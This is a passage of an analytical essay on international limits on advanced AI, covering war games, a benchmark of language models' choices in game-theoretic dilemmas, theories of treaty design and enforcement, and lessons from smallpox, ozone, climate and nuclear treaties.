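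There is still little published evidence on that second problem. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations, but the reports on Two Moonshots, the rogue AI attack and a third scenario cover only 20 runs. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the third scenario, a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, which 119 participants played in ten exercises. In August 2026, the American defence think tank CNAS (2026) was still recommending an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of AGI.

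### What the designers decide

A war game's designers set its payoffs, sometimes unintentionally. In a game at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, a team won outright if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in military power, soft power, budget or cyber power for one round. The participant playing China noticed that China started with five cyber points to America's four, and decided to build up cyber power through secret, hard-to-trace actions. This was sensible under rules that rewarded dominance. If the designers had made every team lose when any team pulled far ahead, the same player might have looked for a treaty.

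The same participant expected the other players to be kind people who privately wanted the game to end well. Players' backgrounds can therefore bias the result towards cooperation as well as away from it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that such biases are difficult to assess or control for, and that war games make players unrealistically inclined to act. This matters for AI limits because restraint often means doing nothing. A real government might let a rival's announcement pass and wait for better intelligence, but players who have set aside time for a crisis game rarely want to wait.

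The small number of runs limits what anyone can infer, even from a consistent result. If a race broke out in all six plays of a game, the chance of a race in each play could still be as low as about 61%, since at that rate all six would end in a race about one time in 20. If there were only two plays and both ended in a race, the chance could be as low as about 22%.

Players also face no real consequences, so they may take more risks than a president would, or trust an opponent more because they are on friendly terms outside the game. We therefore can't use war games to estimate how likely a race is. They are better for finding possibilities that the formal models leave out, such as an attack by the side that is behind, a government misled by its own companies, or retaliation against the wrong culprit. A single game can show that a capable person might think of a particular move, and governments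 can then ask whether their treaty would withstand it.

Forecasters also tend to use them this way. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Its popularity is a further difficulty, because players who have read it may act out the race it describes.

### Language models in the same dilemmas

Computers can play far more games than people can. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 dangerous situations built as simple two-player games. The test measures how models choose, not how states would, although governments may come to rely on models for advice.

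To build the scenarios, Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to identify which entries involved strategic interaction and which games might describe them. It selected 604, and each fitted three different games on average, so a short description of a risk usually isn't enough to tell whether the players are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each pairing and discarded the weak ones. When two people classified 30 of the finished stories without seeing the payoffs, they agreed on 26.

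In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy the weapons quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus accepted the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose quick deployment.

In the main test, each model played against itself. The table shows how often the models made the choice that was best for the two players together.

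| Game | Scenarios | Average | Highest model | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 317 | 57% | 85% | 20% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 92% | 36% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 92% | 50% |
| Coordination with different favourites | 141 | 47% | 68% | 23% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Overall, the models made the jointly best choice 61% of the time. Results varied widely, and more capable models did not consistently do better. All 15 models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so their individual scores are already out of date.

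Some results are the reverse of what game theory predicts. Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini each cooperated 27 or 28 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating always gives a player the higher payoff, than in the assurance game, where cooperation is an equilibrium. Gemini 3 Flash's results matched the theory, with cooperation in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of assurance games. Models that show the reverse pattern may be responding more to how the story sounds than to its payoffs.

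The models' choices changed with the presentation, which supports this suspicion. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the jointly best choice became about 11 percentage points less common in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, which is to cheat, in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who describes a crisis in words could therefore get different advice from one who gives the same model a payoff table. In the coordination games, shuffling the order of the options reduced success by about 10 points, because models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

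A model with a high score doesn't always give good advice, either. The benchmark rewards cooperation, but in a prisoner's dilemma a government that cooperates while the other cheats gets its worst result. If one defence minister followed Claude 4.5 Opus in the weapons scenario and the other followed Grok 4.1 Fast, the first country would disarm alone. When Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, scores fell by six points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes differences between how language models and human experts behave in war games, which is another reason not to treat a model's choice as a forecast of a government's.

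Cobben and colleagues also tested five ways to improve the results, using six of the models. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player, which raised the share of jointly best choices from 62% to about 93%. Binding contracts raised it only to about 65%. Each intervention was a passage of text added to the story, so the models only had to believe that a trustworthy mediator existed, while Washington and Beijing would have to find one. Models trained to follow instructions may also be more inclined than governments to do what a mediator recommends.

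In chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight. If the danger from AI comes mostly from rivalry, so that a lone racer is fairly safe, two governments could make the same mistake, each treating the other's promise of restraint as a chance to race.

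## What theories of treaty design predict, and what samples of treaties show

Experimenters and game designers decide in advance whether their players can inspect or punish each other, whereas governments decide this for themselves when they write a treaty. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, puts the number of international agreements and updates in force at nearly 200,000. If governments fit a treaty's rules to the problem it has to solve, these agreements should show what enforcement they think each game needs.

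### Cheating and choosing

In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two ways for states to make decisions jointly. States in a prisoner's dilemma need *collaboration*, with ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance. *Coordination* is enough when they are choosing a common standard, because a convention is self-enforcing once they have one.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected that scholars were treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Suppose the United States and China want to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, but each prefers its own reporting format. They may argue about the format for years, but once they agree, neither gains by sending warnings the other can't read. This part of a treaty therefore needs no inspectors, even if a cap on training does.

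Lisa Martin added assurance games and *suasion* games to the list in 1992. In a suasion game, one state cooperates whatever the others do, and the others take advantage of it. The cooperating state can change their behaviour only with threats or promises about something else they care about. Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, is a suasion game.

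Martin argued that states in an assurance game mainly need information about what the others want. They can't get it just by asking, because a state that has decided to race wants its rival to believe that it will hold back. With the payoffs in the first table, the racing state gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races too. Drivers choosing a side of the road have no such reason to mislead each other. States in an assurance game may therefore need inspectors as well as talks.

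### The rational design project

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, turn ideas like these into predictions about treaties. They assume that states design institutions to advance their own goals. They consider the temptation to cheat (enforcement), disagreement over who gets what (distribution), the number of states and the inequalities among them, and uncertainty. States may be uncertain about what others are doing, what others want, or what the consequences of an agreement will be.

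In response, states choose who belongs (membership), which issues to cover (scope), how much to leave to a common body (centralization), how to make decisions (control) and how to adapt the rules (flexibility).

Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by how much states must value the future for cooperation to last. For example, if the temptation payoff in the yearly prisoner's dilemma rose from 4 to 6, the minimum δ (the weight on next year's payoffs) would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

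Theories of treaty design predict that states will restrict membership more when enforcement is harder. Free riding gets worse as groups grow, and if the only penalty is to suspend cooperation, one unreliable member can ruin the agreement for the rest. A small club can also keep its benefits for members, which gives outsiders a reason to meet its conditions.

This advice is hard to apply to AI. An alliance can refuse to defend a country that stays out, but a treaty that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects outsiders, and an excluded developer might cause the catastrophe. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with ozone-depleting chemicals, where it is virtually impossible to prevent free riding by exclusion. An AI treaty could still reserve chips, models or joint research for states that comply, while trying to get every capable state to accept the limit.

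States also restrict membership when they are unsure what others want. A demanding entry condition can deter a state that intends to cheat, but only if monitoring is reasonably good. Suppose an honest state gains 2 when joint restraint replaces a race, and a cheat also gains 2 by joining and racing in secret. Any entry condition burdensome enough to deter the cheat would also deter the honest state. But if inspectors would stop half of all cheats before they gained anything, a cheat could expect to gain only 1. An entry condition with a burden between 1 and 2 would then deter the cheat, while the honest state would still gain by joining.

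Distribution problems, by contrast, favor a larger membership. When many states take part, each worries less about how it compares with any one of them, and they have more to trade with each other. A larger membership seems unlikely to help much with AI, because admitting Brazil would do little to ease China's fear of an American lead.

Applied to AI limits, the predictions suggest rather different treaties for the two games:

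| Feature | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A small group at first, with benefits reserved for those who comply | Any state that passes a demanding entry test |
| Scope | Linked to trade, chips or something else a cheat would lose | Can stay narrow |
| Central body | Detects breaches, judges them and authorizes penalties | Confirms that members are keeping to the limit |

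Linking issues has drawbacks, because each added issue gives some state another chance to hold out for a better deal, and a breakdown over one can spread to the others. A central body can help even if it has no power to punish. For instance, the World Trade Organization authorizes retaliation so that other countries don't mistake it for a new violation. An AI treaty might need such authorization more than most, because a state that resumed training in response to a breach would look exactly like a state that had broken the treaty first.

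Koremenos and colleagues also expect the largest contributors to demand more control. In her later sample of treaties, Koremenos found that powerful states often get special treatment in monitoring and punishment but seldom get weighted votes. The United States and China might therefore accept equal votes and still insist on choosing who inspects them.

All these predictions assume that future gains are valuable enough to support cooperation. Koremenos and colleagues set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm everything else. They say enforcement outweighs all concerns about distribution in cases such as arms control between states that could paralyse each other with a first strike. Koremenos's *Punishment provisions* (2016) quotes a similar argument from Charles Lipson in 1984 that stable cooperation on security is unlikely when one side can gain an immediate and overwhelming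 advantage by defecting. The theory therefore applies best to AI limits that states agree on early, while a cheat would still need years to gain such an advantage.

### What 234 treaties contain

Koremenos tested such predictions on a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. One team of coders recorded the problems each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded its provisions. Separate teams matter because a coder who has just read a list of penalties might infer that states had been tempted to cheat.

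Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, which may mean only that states report on themselves. About half provide a way to settle disputes. International organizations help to monitor 63% of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Formal penalties are less common, as figures in *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012), an earlier paper by Koremenos, show:

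| Subject | Agreements | With a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

The underlying problem helps predict which agreements have a punishment clause. Other things being equal, an enforcement problem raises the probability of such a clause by about 30 percentage points. A commitment problem, in which a government may later want to break a promise it made sincerely, raises it by about 42 points. Agreements between only two states are about 20 points less likely to have a punishment clause, since either state can respond to a breach without organizing others.

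These estimates also give predictions for a security treaty with the features of an AI limit. Each column below adds a problem to those in the previous column.

| Security treaty | None of these problems | Temptation to cheat | Hidden behaviour too | Commitment problem too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2% | 14% | 25% | 76% |
| More than two states | 14% | 46% | 63% | 96% |

A pact between Washington and Beijing might thus contain no formal penalties unless each doubted that the other's future leaders would keep it. A wider treaty probably would include penalties. The effect of hidden behaviour was not statistically significant, so it is the weakest part of these predictions. Koremenos suggests that states respond to hidden behaviour mainly by seeking better information.

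Overall, the model classifies 85% of the agreements correctly, compared with 67% for guessing that none has a punishment clause. The evidence on security agreements is thin because only eight in the sample have such a clause. Koremenos also counts a right to complain to the UN Security Council as a punishment clause, which would not deter the United States or China, since both have vetoes there.

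Fourteen agreements have no punishment clause even though the model puts the chance of one at 50% or more. Koremenos suggests that states may have left the penalties implicit. A convention against financing terrorism has no punishment clause, yet the Security Council adopted a resolution that in effect enforces it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lacks formal penalties despite a severe enforcement problem. The members of the 14 agreements differ more from each other on two measures of democracy than the members of other agreements do. Perhaps different kinds of government find it harder to agree on written penalties. If this pattern holds, the United States and China might well leave their penalties unwritten.

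This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. When a treaty lacks the penalties the theory predicts, states may be relying on informal punishment, or they may have failed to agree on penalties and signed anyway. Only a study of what happened after breaches can distinguish the two.

States may also leave out strong enforcement because using it can hurt all the parties. Guzman's *The Cost of Credibility* applies this reasoning to mandatory dispute settlement. It encourages compliance by increasing the penalty for a violation, but leaves the parties jointly worse off when a violation occurs anyway. For AI, cutting off trade after an accidental breach could hurt both countries without making anyone safer. When a deliberate breach could be catastrophic, however, deterring it is worth a much larger loss from occasional mistakes.

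### Do states keep treaties because the treaties ask for little?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately for gain. In their view, violations more often happen because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry out its promises, or circumstances change faster than states can adapt. They therefore recommend clarifying rules, sharing information and helping struggling governments, and see little need for sanctions.

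An AI limit could fail in these ways. A ministry might not know what was running in every data centre, or two governments might count the computation in a training run differently. Punishing such breaches as if they were deliberate could restart a race that neither government wanted.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but rejects the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. The *depth* of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States often write shallow treaties, so high compliance may show only that the treaties required little of them. A deeper treaty usually gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

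If no developer plans a training run larger than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a treaty with a ceiling of 10<sup>28</sup> would have perfect compliance without inspections, but it would prevent nothing. A ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, would make every developer give up something valuable. Governments could therefore learn almost nothing from compliance with the looser treaty about whether the stricter one would hold. The same caution applies when companies keep promises to test their models, if they would have run the tests anyway.

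Koremenos's sample bears on both positions. If most breaches came from a lack of capacity, we would expect treaties to offer help to states that can't comply, but only six of the 234 do, while 77 provide for punishment (though Koremenos notes that help may also be informal). And if all treaties were shallow, it would be odd for states to negotiate penalties at all, or to include them more often where the temptation to cheat is greater. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the book's opening chapter, Koremenos argues that states in a prisoner's dilemma will not comply without suitable provisions for disputes or punishment. The sample supports only the weaker conclusion that governments expect penalties to matter. It can't show that the penalties worked, because it doesn't record what states did afterwards.

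The two approaches can be combined. Inspectors might treat a first discrepancy as a mistake and help correct it, while a state that hid a data centre or refused an inspection would face a penalty immediately. Chayes and Chayes judge treaties by whether overall compliance is acceptable given the interests at stake, not by whether it is perfect. For a weakest-link danger, however, only near-perfect compliance would be acceptable.

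### Why patience can delay a treaty

Enforcement also affects whether states reach an agreement at all. Fearon describes cooperation as a problem of bargaining over terms, followed by a problem of enforcing them. If states care a lot about the future, the threat of retaliation deters cheating, but the terms also matter more because states will live with them for longer. Each state may then hold out for a better deal, so a coordination problem that seemed easy to police can take a very long time to solve.

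Suppose two governments both prefer some AI limit to a race, but each wants a version that favours it. The one that gets its way gains 3 compared with racing, and the other gains 1. Either can give in at any time. In the equilibrium where neither is certain to give in first, governments that discount the future at 20% a year take five years on average to agree. More patient governments, with a discount rate of 5%, take an average of 20 years.

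A race to AGI makes delay more dangerous. If AGI arrives at a rate of 20% a year and makes the limit worthless, the patient governments will give in sooner, but there is still a 44% chance that AGI will arrive before they agree. That chance falls to 8% if the terms are fairer, with the winner of the argument gaining 2.2 and the loser 1.8.

In this example, the delay comes from patience and unequal terms, so better enforcement that doubled the value of both versions would not change it. Weakening the inspections would therefore be a poor way to speed up the talks. Enforcement harms the talks if it makes the terms more unequal, for example by locking in an American lead that China could otherwise hope to close. The same issue divided Fudenberg and Koh's leader and follower.

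Governments often lower the stakes by agreeing for a limited time, since a state that accepts poor terms for three years can try to improve them in the fourth. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a finite duration, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements. For an AI limit, though, an expiry date could create a known last round and make restraint unravel, unless states expect to renew the limit before it expires. Reviewing the terms at fixed intervals while the limit stays in force would avoid that problem, but a disappointed state might then threaten to leave at each review.

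### The treaties that are missing

Koremenos's sample contains only agreements that states concluded and registered, so it omits failed negotiations, which are common. Konken (2021) traced every negotiation towards a preferential trade agreement that the United States or Canada began between 1980 and 2020. The two countries signed and ratified 35 agreements, while 31 other attempts produced no treaty. Konken and Lee (2020), in *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, note that researchers have paid little attention to such failures, partly because data on them are scarce.

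These missing cases could make enforcement look easier to arrange than it is. Suppose states begin 100 negotiations over problems with a strong temptation to cheat. In 30 they agree on penalties and sign, in 20 they sign without penalties, and in 50 they give up because they can't find a penalty they would all accept. A researcher who sampled only the finished treaties would find penalties in 60% of them, even though only 30% of the negotiations produced them. Koremenos herself believes that states often won't ratify an agreement that lacks the right provisions, which makes this bias a serious possibility.

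*Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), an appendix to her book, replies that selection is harmless when the available treaties are exactly the ones a researcher wants to explain, or a subset of them that is random with respect to the relationship under study. That is a reasonable defence of a study of how states design the treaties they conclude. But it helps less in judging whether the United States and China could conclude an AI treaty at all, since the talks most like theirs may be the ones that failed.

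The Treaty Series also leaves out secret understandings and political promises that states never register as treaties. If the "joint guardrails" that President Trump announced remain an unregistered political promise, they would not appear in a future version of the sample, even if both governments kept to them.

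## Past treaties as tests of the theory: smallpox, ozone, climate and nuclear weapons

The enforcement written into a treaty is what its negotiators expected to need, and only the treaty's history can show whether it was enough. Drawing on such histories, Barrett argues in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. In *The Paris Agreement* (2016), slides for a talk, he asks why negotiators don't use the international system for what it does well. If he is right, the designers of an AI limit should try to turn the problem into an assurance game and expect little from a treaty that depends on punishment.

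Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the model behind the pessimistic half of this claim. It is a prisoner's dilemma among N countries, in which each contribution takes 1 from the contributor's payoff and adds b to every country's payoff. Countries first choose whether to join a treaty. Members then decide together whether to contribute, while each outsider decides alone.

Members contribute only if there are more than 1/b of them, because a smaller group would lose by it. Membership therefore stops at the first whole number above 1/b. If one member left at that point, the rest would stop contributing, while any further country does better by staying outside. With 100 countries, the results are:

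| Value of each contribution to each country (b) | Members | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all 100 contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 116 | 2,900 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 68 | 200 |
| 0.0105 | 96 | 4.8 | 5 |

The treaty with 96 members achieves nearly all the gains available to it, but those gains are very small. Barrett proved a similar result in 1998, that some 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only if the total gains are small. In the successes he points to, states escaped this game.

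### Smallpox: a weakest link that needed help

In 1967 smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in developing countries, although rich countries had already eliminated it at home. The last natural case occurred ten years later. Eradication is a weakest-link good because it requires eliminating the disease everywhere.

Barrett's simplified model shows why countries might all want to help eradicate a disease. Suppose a country gets 3 by vaccinating just enough to keep the disease under control. Eliminating it at home takes more vaccination and leaves the country with 2, because the disease can return from abroad. But if every country eliminates it, nobody has to vaccinate again, which is worth another 4 to each. R is then 6, T and P are both 3, and S is 2. This is an assurance game, in which a country should eliminate the disease if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance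 that all the others will. A free rider gains nothing, because the other countries have to keep vaccinating while the disease survives in even one country.

Eradication isn't always this easy. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows that the last country with a disease may not want to eliminate it, partly because fewer infections reach that country once its neighbours have eliminated the disease. If elimination would cost the last country 10 and gain it only 6, the country is in effect in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rest of the world would gain 50, the other countries can pay the missing 4.

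Poor countries had an incentive to eliminate smallpox but often lacked the means. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, reports that India gained about $150 million a year from eradication, while eliminating the disease cost it about $17 million more than it was already spending. India and many other poor countries had tried to eliminate smallpox on their own and failed because they lacked technical and managerial expertise. Threatening them with penalties would have achieved nothing, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to impose any, so it relied on vaccination, technical help and surveillance to find the remaining outbreaks.

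According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors provided $98 million to eradicate smallpox, and the countries where it was endemic provided $200 million. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year in vaccination costs. Barrett values those savings at about $5 billion, 50 times the international contribution. This return made the donors a privileged group in Olson's sense.

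Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. The WHO's members approved the campaign's first budget by only two votes, and for seven years cash donations came to less than $200,000 a year. Barrett suggests that the United States hoped others would pay, and that no group of Americans gained enough to lobby for the campaign. So the leading AI states might underfund a cheap safety measure even if each would benefit from paying for it alone. But CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the smallpox campaign during the Cold War, so rivalry did not prevent cooperation on a shared danger.

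### Ozone: making it costly to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer wherever they are released. Protecting the layer depends on aggregate effort, so a country that kept using CFCs could benefit while others paid to replace them. It might even attract the industries other countries were closing down, a problem economists call *leakage*.

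The 1987 Montreal Protocol dealt with this by banning trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. A country's best choice then depends on how many others have joined. Take 100 countries again, and let each one's contribution cost 1 and be worth 0.05 to every country. If a trade ban costs each side 0.02 for every partner it loses, a country gains by joining once at least

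(N − 1)/2 + (1 − b)/(2g)

others have joined, where g is the loss per partner. Here that means 74 others. Below this tipping point each country prefers to stay out, and from there on each prefers to join. The trade ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as the linked trade agreements did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

Payments reduce the number of countries needed to reach the tipping point. If a fund covers half of each country's cost, 61 others are enough. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries also got more time to phase out the chemicals.

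The Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least 11 states, with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption, had ratified it, so its first members avoided the danger of imposing the ban too early. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* traces the protocol's growth from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations. Developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010.

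It is harder to show that the trade ban caused this growth. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, and fitted the model to their ratification dates. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Wagner found early members drawing in others, as the tipping theory predicts. The economists Murdoch and Sandler had argued in 1997 that the protocol's first targets only matched what countries would have done voluntarily, because richer countries had already cut CFCs by more. But Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that Murdoch and Sandler had relied largely on estimated emissions, and that the pattern did not hold in the figures countries reported to the United Nations. This removes one reason to think the early treaty required no more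 than voluntary cuts, but it does not prove that the treaty required more.

Members never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett thinks outsiders believed the threat because a ban would also have protected members from leakage, so members had reason to carry it out. The treaty is more lenient with members that fall behind. The World Bank describes a procedure that concentrates on helping them comply and suspends their rights only in extreme cases.

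Monitoring relies on national reports of production and trade, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The breach took about six years to expose, but it did not stop the ozone layer from recovering.

### Climate: penalties that countries imposed on themselves

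Governments have usually treated climate change as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country must promise to cut its own emissions. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the same target for their own emissions, and all four missed it. Global emissions rose by 32% between 1988 and 2004.

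The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emissions limits for industrialized countries, and in 2001 its members agreed on a penalty for exceeding them. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But each country also had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so it could cancel the penalty by insisting on a limit 130 tonnes higher, or postpone the extra cuts by exceeding its limit again. The penalty wasn't legally binding either, since that would have required an amendment that countries were free to reject.

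The rules did let other members bar a violator from trading emission permits, but this would have hurt some of the countries that had complied. Barring a large seller raises the price for buyers, and barring a large buyer lowers it for sellers.

Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European tariffs took effect. Here the injured party could impose the penalty itself, and the penalty fell on the offender.

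Everyone could see what Canada was doing under Kyoto, so monitoring was not the treaty's main problem. Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. In 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw, and the treaty had no penalty for leaving. The United States had never ratified it. Barrett (2015) observes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that the treaty's legal force stopped neither country. A penalty for missing a target does little to deter a country that can leave the treaty before the penalty applies.

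Most of Kyoto's other members had given up very little. China and India had no limits to meet, and Russia's limit was well above its actual emissions. After the United States refused to join, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Negotiators kept them in the treaty by granting that credit, which reduced the emissions cuts they had to make.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 went further in this direction. Its 195 negotiating states reached consensus by giving up negotiated limits and letting each country choose its own pledge. Barrett calls the agreement self-enforcing, but only because it is voluntary. The United States has still left it twice.

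*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* estimates the effects of the Kyoto and Paris agreements by comparing countries that took on commitments with a weighted average of countries that didn't, chosen to match their earlier emissions. It finds no statistically detectable effect from either agreement.

The same method does find a sharp fall in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases, under the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Kigali had about as many participants as Paris, drawn from the same pool of states in the same years, but it also had Montreal's trade restrictions. The paper concludes that the treaty's design made the difference. The design is probably part of the explanation, but HFCs are also much easier to replace than coal and oil, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the trade restrictions.

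### Nuclear weapons: a treaty that survived its exceptions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 members. It recognizes five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and the others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. Many members don't want a bomb as long as their neighbours don't build one, which makes their situation an assurance game or even harmony. But a state with a dangerous rival can be tempted to build a bomb in secret even if the rival complies.

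Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For a long time they concentrated on sites that governments declared, and they missed a secret programme in Iraq that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since sought wider access. The treaty sets no penalties, so any sanctions on a violator have to come from outside it.

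India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so a state can build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave. States can also join late, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling its six weapons.

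None of the exceptions caused the treaty to collapse. Each new nuclear state adds to the danger, but most members still preferred to do without the bomb after India or North Korea had built one. American alliances probably helped, because they protected countries such as Japan and West Germany that had no nuclear weapons of their own. This makes it difficult to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused and how much would have happened without it.

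### Is coordination the easy part?

Barrett selected smallpox and ozone because they went well. In an interview with Dreifus (2015), he called them probably the two greatest successes of modern international cooperation and said that the world had "cooperated flawlessly" in both. But in his own account, the smallpox campaign was much closer to failure than that, and he lists earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria that did fail.

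Polio is a better test, because Barrett made his prediction in advance. In 2004 he judged that eradicating it would be a Nash equilibrium if countries could then stop vaccinating, and that existing institutions could therefore achieve it. The United States stood to save about $230 million a year. The campaign was due to finish by about 2005, but polio was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan 20 years later. Governments' incentives to eradicate polio don't help vaccinators reach children in areas those governments don't control.

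The other half of the claim, that states enforce badly, depends partly on how we classify the cases. In 2008 Barrett attributed Montreal's success to a trade ban that enforced participation, but in 2016 he attributed it to coordinated behaviour. Both descriptions are accurate, because the threat of punishment created the assurance game. So Montreal is also a success for enforcement, as is the WTO's handling of the steel tariffs.

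These successes differ from Kyoto in that the penalty falls mainly on the offender. The study of Kyoto and Paris calls this *club reciprocity*, in which members deny an offender something they can withhold from it alone. Under *collective reciprocity*, the only threat is to stop supplying the public good, which hurts everyone. This distinction explains why states failed to enforce limits on greenhouse gases, and it fits the record better than a general rule that states are bad at enforcement.

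Barrett acknowledges that Montreal also had unusual advantages. Ozone loss threatened every country with more skin cancer, replacing CFCs cost relatively little, and the companies that made them were best placed to sell the substitutes. A trade ban might have failed without these conditions.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Problem | Private gain from a breach | Visibility of a breach | States that must take part | Substitutes |
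|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Almost none | Outbreaks are fairly easy to find | Every country with the disease | None needed |
| CFCs | Modest | High for trade; years for secret production | All large producers and users | Good and fairly cheap |
| Greenhouse gases | Large | High | All large emitters | Improving, but costly to adopt everywhere |
| Nuclear weapons | Large for a few insecure states | Moderate; some programmes stayed hidden | Most states able to build them | Alliances, for some states |
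| Frontier AI | Possibly decisive | High for large data centres, low for research | The United States and China now, others later | Less capable AI, for ordinary uses |

Only a few states lead in AI, an advantage that climate negotiators never had. The greatest obstacle is how much a state could gain by breaching the limits. In the CFC trade ban example, a country that stays out saves 1. If staying out were worth 3, there would be no tipping point, because even a lone outsider facing 99 members would lose only 1.98 in trade. A ban on selling chips to outsiders would hurt a country that depends on imported chips much more than a ban on selling it refrigerators, and it would also slow the country's AI programme. But it would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

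A substitute reduces what countries give up by joining a treaty. Governments could ban CFCs without giving up refrigerators, and under a cap on the most capable models they could still use weaker or specialized AI for much of medicine, science and business. AI companies might support such a cap if they expected to sell the permitted systems, just as CFC makers supported limits when they expected to sell the substitutes. But weaker models would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals.

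Countries could also stop vaccinating once smallpox had been eliminated everywhere, whereas an AI limit may have to last indefinitely. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models diseases against which countries must keep vaccinating forever. Without travel restrictions or other penalties, only three of the model's 15 identical countries form a stable coalition, because the rest benefit from their neighbours' vaccination. Maintaining an AI limit is more like vaccinating against these diseases, and better chips and algorithms would make the limit harder to maintain each year.

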